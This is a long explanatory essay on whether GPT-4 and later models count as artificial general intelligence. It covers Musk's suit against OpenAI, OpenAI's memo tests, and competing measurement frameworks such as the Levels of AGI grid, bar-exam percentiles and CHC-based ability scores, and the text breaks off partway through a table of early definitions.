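# Is GPT-4 artificial general intelligence? Definitions, autonomy, new problems and the share of economic work

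## The claim that GPT-4 is AGI, and OpenAI's answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed label for AI with broad ability, roughly at the human level or above. For a long time the dispute concerned only a few researchers. Then in February 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, claiming that its language model GPT-4 was already AGI. OpenAI denied it. A senior executive told staff that GPT-4 did too little of the economy's work, and that a real AGI would be highly autonomous and able to find new solutions to old problems. People were still debating whether an AGI must meet any of those conditions in September 2026, when they were having much the same argument about GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger OpenAI model.

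### Language models and the word "general"

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It answers a question by predicting a token, adding it to the text and repeating this until the answer is complete. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models with one another or with people. A harness is the software around a model. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists its usual parts as prompt assembly, access to tools, memory management and error recovery. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another.

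OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and paying subscribers used it through ChatGPT. It came before OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, and before the agent products that operate a computer for a user.

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which does one task or a fixed set of them. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, give the example of a chess program that plays superbly but can't help with an essay on the causes of the First World War. The people who first organized around the idea of AGI were outsiders in their own field. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, they persisted through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when the field was at a low point. Ben Goertzel, one of them, remembers that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines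 was taken for "a nutcase". They expected machines to surpass the human level one day, but Goertzel regards that level as an arbitrary point on the way. Many people now use "AGI" to mean something superhuman or even conscious, which is a large part of why arguments about it make little progress.

GPT-4 was broader than a chess program. Baum and Villasenor cite reported scores of 163 on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and 1410 on the SAT, the college admission test. But it also failed in ways that no applicant with those scores would. For WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), a reporter asked ChatGPT for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. Six of its ten words broke the rule, and when the reporter asked which were wrong, it named three that were right. WIRED then tried GPT-4 several times with different wordings. Even when the first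 list was perfect, GPT-4 often apologised for it and answered the follow-up question wrongly.

In the month GPT-4 was released, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, with help from OpenAI, wrote a preprint called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields without special prompting, and concluded that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. WIRED noted that they openly acknowledged it could not do all human labour.

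Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of using research papers for "P.R. pitches". The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more useful criticism, that people judging such systems "mistake performance for competence". When a person does well on a law exam, we can safely infer that they can do many other things, including finding the third letter of a word. That inference was much weaker for GPT-4, so its exam results were worse evidence of general ability than they seemed.

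### Musk's complaint

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board three years later. He filed his suit on 29 February 2024, alleging breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices (Metz, 2024). He said that he, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (later OpenAI's chief executive and its president) had agreed to develop AGI in a nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity, and to keep the work open except for safety reasons. He argued that OpenAI broke this "Founding Agreement" when it kept GPT-4's design secret and let Microsoft build the model into its Office software.

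One could make most of that case without saying that GPT-4 is AGI, but the label mattered because of Microsoft's licence. Musk's lawyers wrote, in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman*, that Microsoft's exclusive licence of September 2020 covered only pre-AGI technology. If GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it.

Musk's lawyers acknowledged that the licence left it to OpenAI's own board to determine whether the company had attained AGI, so they challenged the board's fitness to decide. The directors had fired Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of them were gone. Musk alleged that Altman had hand-picked their replacements with Microsoft's approval, and that the new directors knew too little about AI to make the decision independently. He wanted the court to decide instead whether GPT-4 or a successor counted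 as AGI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk thinks GPT-4 is AGI, sues OpenAI*.

The evidence for the claim was thin. Musk's lawyers relied on the sentence from the Microsoft preprint, which carried some weight because it came from researchers at the company that stood to lose its licence. But the lawyers quoted the whole sentence, including "yet still incomplete", which weakens it as evidence that GPT-4 is AGI. They also maintained that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average human. The Decoder objected that reasoning was a weak point of GPT-4 on other tests, such as GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer. The lawyers also cited Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project that they said had "an even stronger claim to AGI", though they had only press reports about it. They made both the GPT-4 and the Q* allegations "on information and belief", a legal formula for statements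 that the person making them believes but does not know at first hand.

### The three tests in Kwon's memo

OpenAI did not comment publicly when Musk filed. Its answer on AGI reached the press through a memo that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent to employees the next day, Friday 1 March, and that Axios' *Memos* (2024) quoted at length. Kwon's reply contains three separate tests:

1. **Share of economic work.** GPT-4 could solve "small tasks in many jobs", Kwon granted, but the ratio of the work people do to the work GPT-4 does in the economy "remains staggeringly high".
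2. **High autonomy.** An AGI, he wrote, will be "a highly autonomous system". Autonomy here is a matter of how far a system can pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing or correcting it.
3. **New solutions to longstanding challenges.** The same sentence continues with "capable enough to devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges", and Kwon added flatly that GPT-4 could not do that.

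Kwon wrote this staff memo within a day of a lawsuit, so it would be unfair to read it as closely as a statute, but two ambiguities matter to anyone who wants to use it as a standard. He wrote that an AGI "will be" such a system, which could be a definition or a prediction about what AGI will be like. He also put autonomy and new solutions in the same sentence, so his denial might cover both or only the second. He conceded more clearly that GPT-4 can handle small tasks in many jobs. Such a system already has some breadth, so his objection was not that GPT-4 was narrow.

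By then, OpenAI's own definition of AGI was almost six years old. Its Charter, published in April 2018 (the date comes from The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018)), defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The memo repeats the autonomy condition word for word, but not the other two.

The Charter's economic condition concerns what a system can do better than people, but Kwon counted the work GPT-4 was actually doing. A system that outperformed people at nearly every job, but that no employer had yet bought, would pass the Charter's test and fail Kwon's. Conversely, a cheap, mediocre program that outperformed no one could shift Kwon's ratio a long way by taking over a large part of the world's paperwork.

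The demand for new solutions to longstanding challenges is an addition to the Charter's definition. A system could outperform people at most economically valuable work, including accounting, logistics, law and software, and never solve a problem that had defeated every human expert. One could argue that the Charter implies the demand, because research is economically valuable work and a system that beats people at most such work would presumably be good at research, but "most" does not have to include research.

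Kwon did not need the extra condition to deny that GPT-4 was AGI, though OpenAI did have a reason to deny it, given what the licence said. Baum and Villasenor, who had no stake in the case, had judged in July 2023 that the systems of the day were "nowhere near" capable of meeting the Charter's definition. They also collected three other definitions, from the journalist Hal Hodson, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the Microsoft group. They found that OpenAI's was the only one to mention economic value and the only one to require that AI outperform people rather than match them. OpenAI has not been consistent, however. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention autonomy, the economy or discovery. GPT-4's status therefore depended a good deal on which definition one used, and some definitions were too vague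 to settle the question.

### How the case ended

Musk withdrew this first suit in June 2024 and brought a new one in federal court that August. The new suit went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 on claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

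So no court has ruled on whether GPT-4 is AGI, and this jury probably would not have done so even if Musk had sued in time. According to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal analysis *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the jurors answered the verdict form's questions on the time limit and then, following the form's instructions, skipped the rest, which were about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and whether anyone had enriched themselves unjustly. By that description, the case was no longer about whether GPT-4 is AGI.

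Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported. Because other parts of the case are still pending, he first needed a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, and he asked for one on 19 May. Mondaq reported some time after 10 August 2026 that the court had not entered that judgment and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. An appeal may be hard to win, because the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, and Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, points out that the jury's finding on timing was one of fact, which makes it harder to overturn. The judge has appointed a mediator, and Musk's antitrust claims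 and OpenAI's counterclaims continue, but neither set depends on what counts as AGI.

### The same dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and this time the claim of AGI came from inside the company. Brockman told reporters that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from the technology site The New Stack. Siegler thinks AGI is now a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. In a separate interview Brockman went further and said that, personally, "I do think we're there". A few days after the launch Jensen Huang, chief executive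 of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge.

In 2024, Kwon denied that GPT-4 was AGI and gave tests that others could check. Brockman and Huang later said that Astra was AGI, but neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes. Altman had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

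The experts who disagreed had different reasons. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is the same objection as the one about the letter "k", and its strength depends on whether AGI is defined as requiring reliability on easy tasks or only strength across many. The ARC Prize Foundation, on whose benchmark Astra had just scored very highly, saw "meaningful progress" but declined to call it AGI. Goertzel tried Astra himself and found that it only did faster what he could already do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark, which is close to Kwon's third test. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. She seems right about the definitions and measurements,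 but that is a reason to suspend judgement on Astra, not to answer "no". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disagrees with all of them and thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models.

By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and its researcher Noam Brown made the narrower claim that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", which can also be true of a chess program. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that most of the user feedback he gathered was negative. He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants.

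## How general, and compared with whom

In his memo, Kwon granted that GPT-4 could do small tasks in many jobs, but he didn't say how many tasks an AGI has to do, or how well. Anyone who defines AGI has to settle both points before considering autonomy or discovery, and most people do so without noticing.

### The choices inside a definition

Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term AGI among computer scientists in the early 2000s. They meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), including Legg himself, reviewed nine definitions of AGI or something close to it. They objected that Legg and Goertzel's definition leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". It also doesn't specify how many of the tasks the machine must do, or how well. It does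 exclude physical work, since it covers only cognitive tasks.

Proposed definitions and tests of general intelligence use very different tasks. OpenAI's Charter counts economically valuable work, but Morris and colleagues point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value. Gary Marcus proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. To test for a related notion, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman would give a system $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million within several months. A good trading program might pass Suleyman's test and fail all five of Marcus's.

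Marcus's cooking test requires a robot body, but most definitions of AGI don't. Morris and colleagues take a middle position, that physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives physical skill much more weight. It proposes a generality score in which sensorimotor ability counts for half and the average of all the cognitive domains for the other half. Either weighting is defensible, but on the LAPITHS score even a chatbot with perfect cognitive scores would get only 50%, because it has no sensorimotor ability.

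The reference group, meaning the people a system has to match, gets less attention than the tasks, but changing it alone can change the verdict.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where that figure came from. The Uniform Bar Exam allots 200 points to multiple choice and 200 to essays. GPT-4 reportedly scored 298, with 158 on the multiple choice and 140 on the essays. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report didn't explain how OpenAI had calculated GPT-4's.

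The figure does roughly match a chart from the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers do much worse than first-timers. Martínez therefore kept GPT-4's score fixed and compared it with other groups:

| Compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays only |
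|---|---|---|
| People who sat the February exam | about 90th | about 69th |
| People who sat the July exam | about 68th | about 48th |
| People sitting the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 45th | about 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts, and the last two are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6. He calculated the standard deviation as (pass mark − mean) / *z*, where *z* is the z-score for the share of people who fall below a known pass mark. He then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. In his abstract, GPT-4 is at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but in his results it is at the 45th, which fits his other numbers better. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, and GPT-4 outscores about 62% of all first-timers, so it outscores 31 of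 the remaining 69, or 45%.

So the same GPT-4 answers scored higher on the bar exam than the typical person who took it, but slightly lower than the typical person who passed.

The right comparison group depends on what the percentile is for. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez says that first-time takers are probably the fairest comparison, or people who pass if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam rejected his conclusion. Their main finding, that GPT-4 passed, doesn't depend on percentiles, because its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

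GPT-4's score also depends on how the test is run. When Martínez gave it only a bare instruction to answer each question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With worked examples and a more tailored prompt, it got 79.5%, which raised it from the 64th percentile of first-time test-takers to the 87th on this half of the exam. The essay score is even less certain, because the lawyers who graded the essays had no official rubric and reported no training as bar examiners. If they were too generous by nine points out of 200, GPT-4's essays would fall below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers.

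Even a reliable exam percentile wouldn't show that GPT-4 could practise law. Legal work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions, and a model trained on a huge amount of legal text is in effect consulting that text during a closed-book exam.

### The grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, wanted a vocabulary that would make such choices visible. They separate performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. This gives a grid with two columns, narrow and general, and a row for each level of performance. Level 0 is for things that aren't AI, such as a calculator. The others are:

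| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
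| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues judge what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use, and they grade autonomy on a separate scale.

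A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best chatbots were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classified the chatbots as "Emerging AGI" and wrote that no public system had reached "Competent AGI".

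Morris and colleagues also use the levels to sort other people's definitions. They think Legg's and Suleyman's definitions best fit Competent AGI, and that OpenAI's Charter is closer to Virtuoso AGI. The view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs fits Emerging AGI. On this scale, GPT-4 was a kind of AGI, as Musk said, but fell far short of what the Charter describes, as OpenAI said. The two sides were using standards three levels apart, which helps explain the lawsuit.

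The grid doesn't remove the old ambiguities, though. "Skilled adults" is a different group for every task, so a Competent AGI has to match the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at programming and the median translator at translation, which no one person can do. In this respect level 2 is a much higher standard than Legg's "tasks people can typically do", which it is supposed to capture. It is also unclear who counts as skilled. GPT-4 was Competent at the bar exam if the group is everyone who sits it, but just missed that level if the group is only those who have passed.

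Morris and colleagues don't always keep to their own rule either. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. By the rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw.

"Levels of AGI" also leaves open how many tasks a system must master. It defines the levels using "most" tasks, but its discussion of testing expects the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that reached the 50th percentile on 60% of tasks would be a Competent AGI by the first standard and presumably not by the second. The paper doesn't propose a benchmark, so nobody can run one to settle the question.

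Critics have found similar gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, commends the framework for treating generality explicitly, but notes that nobody has fixed a procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the two columns with graded levels of generality for AI agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary. The objection seems right, because every system in the dispute over GPT-4 falls somewhere in the wide range between a chess program and a system that can do nearly everything.

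### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of one well-educated adult. They explicitly exclude comparison with the combined knowledge of all such adults. They score AI numerically against this standard and don't count physical skills or economic value.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory using factor analysis, which involves giving many people many different tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. They infer an ability behind each group. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues, who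 include the CHC theorist Kevin McGrew, took ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted tests meant for people. They define AGI as a total score of 100%.

| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | from single letters to long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
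| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in text, sound and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining what happened earlier | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling fluently and without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
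| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4's best result was in general knowledge, where it lost points only on culture. In reading and writing, it got full marks for writing but none for the test of single letters, which fits WIRED's experience with the letter "k". Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the failure on letters to its difficulty with anything smaller than a token. In mathematics, it got full marks for arithmetic, half for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus. It got 4 out of 6 points for retrieving ideas quickly, but none of the 4 points for accuracy because it made up facts too often.

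GPT-4's four zeros have different causes. It scored zero for visual and auditory processing because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it couldn't perceive images or sound. Besides those 20 points, it lost 8 of the 10 points for working memory, which also require seeing or hearing. Missing senses account for at least 28 of the 73 points it lost, and more if one counts the speed tests that use images or a mouse. Someone who thinks a mind can be general without sight or hearing would find its score of 27% too low.

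GPT-4 scored zero for memory storage because it couldn't keep new experiences beyond its context window, the text it can process at one time. The tests include questions about a conversation from yesterday, the ending of a draft shared earlier, and a grocery list mentioned before. GPT-5 also scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI.

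GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning damages Musk's claim more than its other zeros, because it has nothing to do with senses or storage. The tests include logic puzzles, finding the rule behind a pattern, planning a trip under awkward constraints, and working out what a character in a story knows. In one, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the subject has to infer a sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-4 got no points on any of these tests, which is hard to reconcile with the Microsoft researchers' report that it could solve new and difficult tasks. The scoring may partly explain the discrepancy, because the smallest award is a whole percentage point and a model that is sometimes but not reliably right can still score zero. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 points, losing some of the points for finding rules and all of those for card sorting.

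A score of 100% is a higher standard than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything the tests cover, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus or can't repeat a rhythm, and would presumably score below 100%. Everyone would still consider them generally intelligent, so a score below 100% can't by itself prove that a system isn't generally intelligent. But GPT-4's score of 27%, with zero for reasoning and for forming new memories, is far short of 100%. GPT-4 fails by this definition under almost any weighting that gives those two abilities substantial weight.

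### Strengths that hide gaps

A total score can rise for reasons that have little to do with generality. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero for memory storage would score 90%, even though it would forget every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. They also say that weighting the abilities equally is only one of many reasonable options.

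Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, seeks a single number that avoids what he calls compensability, where great strength in one ability makes up for a complete lack of another, as it can in an ordinary average. He argues that human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting storage. In his view, a system that entirely lacks one of these abilities isn't general, even if its average is high.

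His alternative begins with the generalized mean. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the scores for the $n$ abilities, each from 0 to 100. Then

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the exponent $p$ sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. At $p=0$, where the formula as written would mean dividing by zero, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the $n$-th root. With $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest single score. Because powers and products break down when a score is zero, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. He then averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

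$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{AGI}_p\,dp$$

A system with the same score in every ability keeps that score, because its curve is flat. An uneven system scores much lower. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. Fourati quotes the 58% total, which is one point higher than in the edition tabulated above.

The ranking of the two models doesn't change, but GPT-5 no longer seems more than halfway to AGI. Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with results on hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on one, depending on the version, and GPT-4 got about 6% on another. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason for a percentage on one test to equal one on another, and two rough matches could easily be a coincidence.

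Fourati writes that the geometric mean is near zero for both models, but his table gives 16% for GPT-5. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is exactly zero. The 16% comes from replacing that zero with a tiny number and then taking a tenth root, which turns even a millionth into about a quarter. A different tiny number would give a different result. The final 24% depends much less on this choice because it averages over the whole range.

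A deeper problem is how finely to divide abilities. Fourati shows that if the geometric mean is also applied within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% of full marks to 19% or even 5%, depending on the weights. He concludes that even 24% is probably too generous. But the same method would also give some people very low scores. A blind adult would score almost nothing for visual processing, and someone with no ear for music would have a zero among the auditory skills, yet nobody thinks that either lacks general intelligence. Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious gap, but some gaps matter more than others. Amnesia seems much more serious than tone-deafness, and a formula that treats all ten abilities alike doesn't account for that difference.

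### Human tests and machine minds

Tests of human intelligence work partly because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, a well-established finding that Fourati cites. A psychologist can therefore test a few skills and make a decent guess about the rest. For a machine, that guess can be badly wrong. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 out of 10 for reasoning, which illustrates Brooks's point about performance and competence.

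Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. Models could show this correlation and still all have the same gap, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 do in memory storage, so it doesn't establish that machine abilities go together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) adds that AI researchers have mostly argued about "general intelligence" without consulting the literature on human testing, where the phrase already has a definition.

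Two years before the Hendrycks score, Morris and colleagues warned that tests made for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, and may not resemble anything that people value. Companies may also train their models on questions very like the ones in the test, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to reword the questions or use similar new ones. They also define their tasks by description and example instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes the score harder to game, but two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

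It is also unclear whether to test the model alone or the model with its tools. Developers compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory with a very long context window, and for its invented facts with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, because a context window can't hold weeks of experience. That is a fair criticism of the model alone, but a model with a harness that saves notes and reads them back the next day could pass the grocery-list test, just as a person with a bad memory can hold down a job by keeping a notebook. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in the comparison should be allowed their tools.

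Nobody seems to have published a Hendrycks score for GPT-6 Astra or any other 2026 model. In August, the project's page still used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples. When the paper came out in October 2025, its authors thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Some progress since then can't raise the score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a model that solves much harder problems gains nothing there. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 10 were for memory storage, 7 for speed, and 6 each for working memory, retrieval and vision.

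DeepMind's researchers have moved closer to the psychologists. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) write that AGI still has "no clear framework for measuring progress toward it", although Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both this paper and the one that introduced the levels. The paper divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and proposes testing each with held-out tasks, which developers can't use for training, to produce a "cognitive profile" of strengths and weaknesses. A profile shows gaps that an average can hide, but anyone who wants a yes or no from it must still decide how weak the weakest faculty is allowed to be.

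## The argument that generality alone is enough

Some people think it hardly matters how weak the weakest faculty is. In their view GPT-4 was AGI because it was general, and its bad arithmetic, invented facts and amnesia only made it a poor one. Their argument is short:

1. Researchers adopted the term "AGI" to distinguish broad systems from narrow AI.
2. GPT-4 isn't narrow, because it can do tasks that its makers never foresaw.
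3. On most tasks that a person could do entirely in text, GPT-4 does at least as well as an ordinary person.
4. So GPT-4 is AGI, at about the human level, with flaws.

Someone who doubts the comparison with ordinary people can still accept that GPT-4 is an AGI, just a weak one.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (October 2023). They claimed that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. They count five ways in which the models are general: the topics they cover, the tasks they do, the languages they handle, the kinds of input and output they work with, and users' ability to instruct them.

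Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put special weight on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a description or a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training. For example, they define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. Nobody could do that with MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments for them. Even a system trained on many tasks would be narrow in their sense, because engineers would have chosen all the tasks in advance. The example is not ideal, since GPT-4 was bad with letters, but it does show that these models can at least attempt a task somebody has just made up, which is what is new about them.

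Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, defended the same conclusion in 2024 on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that GPT-4 is AGI and that he would be moving the goalposts if he denied it. He thinks the term belongs to the researchers who used it to distinguish their work from narrow AI. He says people worried about AI risk tend to use it for AI that would kill everyone unless somebody aligned it, but he doesn't think GPT-4 has to be that dangerous to count as AGI. He also claims that, on most tasks that can be described, completed and judged in text, GPT-4 will do at least as well as a random person who speaks the right language.

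### What the word was for

The history behind the argument is mostly right. Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that AlexNet, AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the other landmark systems were each trained for a particular purpose. Language models broke that pattern, and "general" is a natural word for the difference.

But the contrast with narrow AI can also support the view that GPT-4 was not AGI. A reader replying to *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post of February 2026, defines narrow AI as AI that does some things as well as a person but not others. By that definition, an AGI must match people at everything, and GPT-4 was a narrow AI with many uses. This stretches the usual meaning of "narrow" a long way, but a system could still be neither narrow nor general.

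In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023), writing with the computer scientist Ernie Davis, made the good objection that nobody can say the most important parts of AGI are finished before knowing what AGI requires. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes or no, but then answer yes without giving a threshold. They spend much of the essay on four reasons people are reluctant to agree: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, and economic worries. Downes, who has some sympathy with the essay, considers one of these a good objection and the other three straw men.

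Marcus did have a definition, which he had worked out in 2022, after consulting Goertzel and Legg, for a bet he wanted to make with Elon Musk. It required reliability, which language models lacked. Marcus says he also asked Legg about the 2023 essay, and that Legg politely confirmed that it lowered the standard. But a definition Marcus wrote in 2022 can't show what the term meant in 2005.

### Who moved the goalposts

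Demski accuses critics of refusing to call a system AGI when they would once have done so. Marcus and Davis also accuse Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of changing the standard for AGI. Definitions published before 2020 are the best evidence for judging both accusations.

Several later papers collect definitions of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one by Mark Gubrud from 1997, and *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes Goertzel's from 2014. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also appeal to a formal definition that Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007. Also that year, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin described AGI in their book *Artificial General Intelligence*, while admitting that the term wasn't fully well defined.

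| Definition | What it asks for | Did GPT-4 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | rivals the brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence | no |
| Legg and Goertzel, early 2000s | does the cognitive tasks people can typically do | depends on how many tasks |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | solves varied complex problems, learns to solve new ones, has some self-understanding and autonomous self-control | in part |
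| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | achieves goals across a wide range of environments | sets no pass mark |
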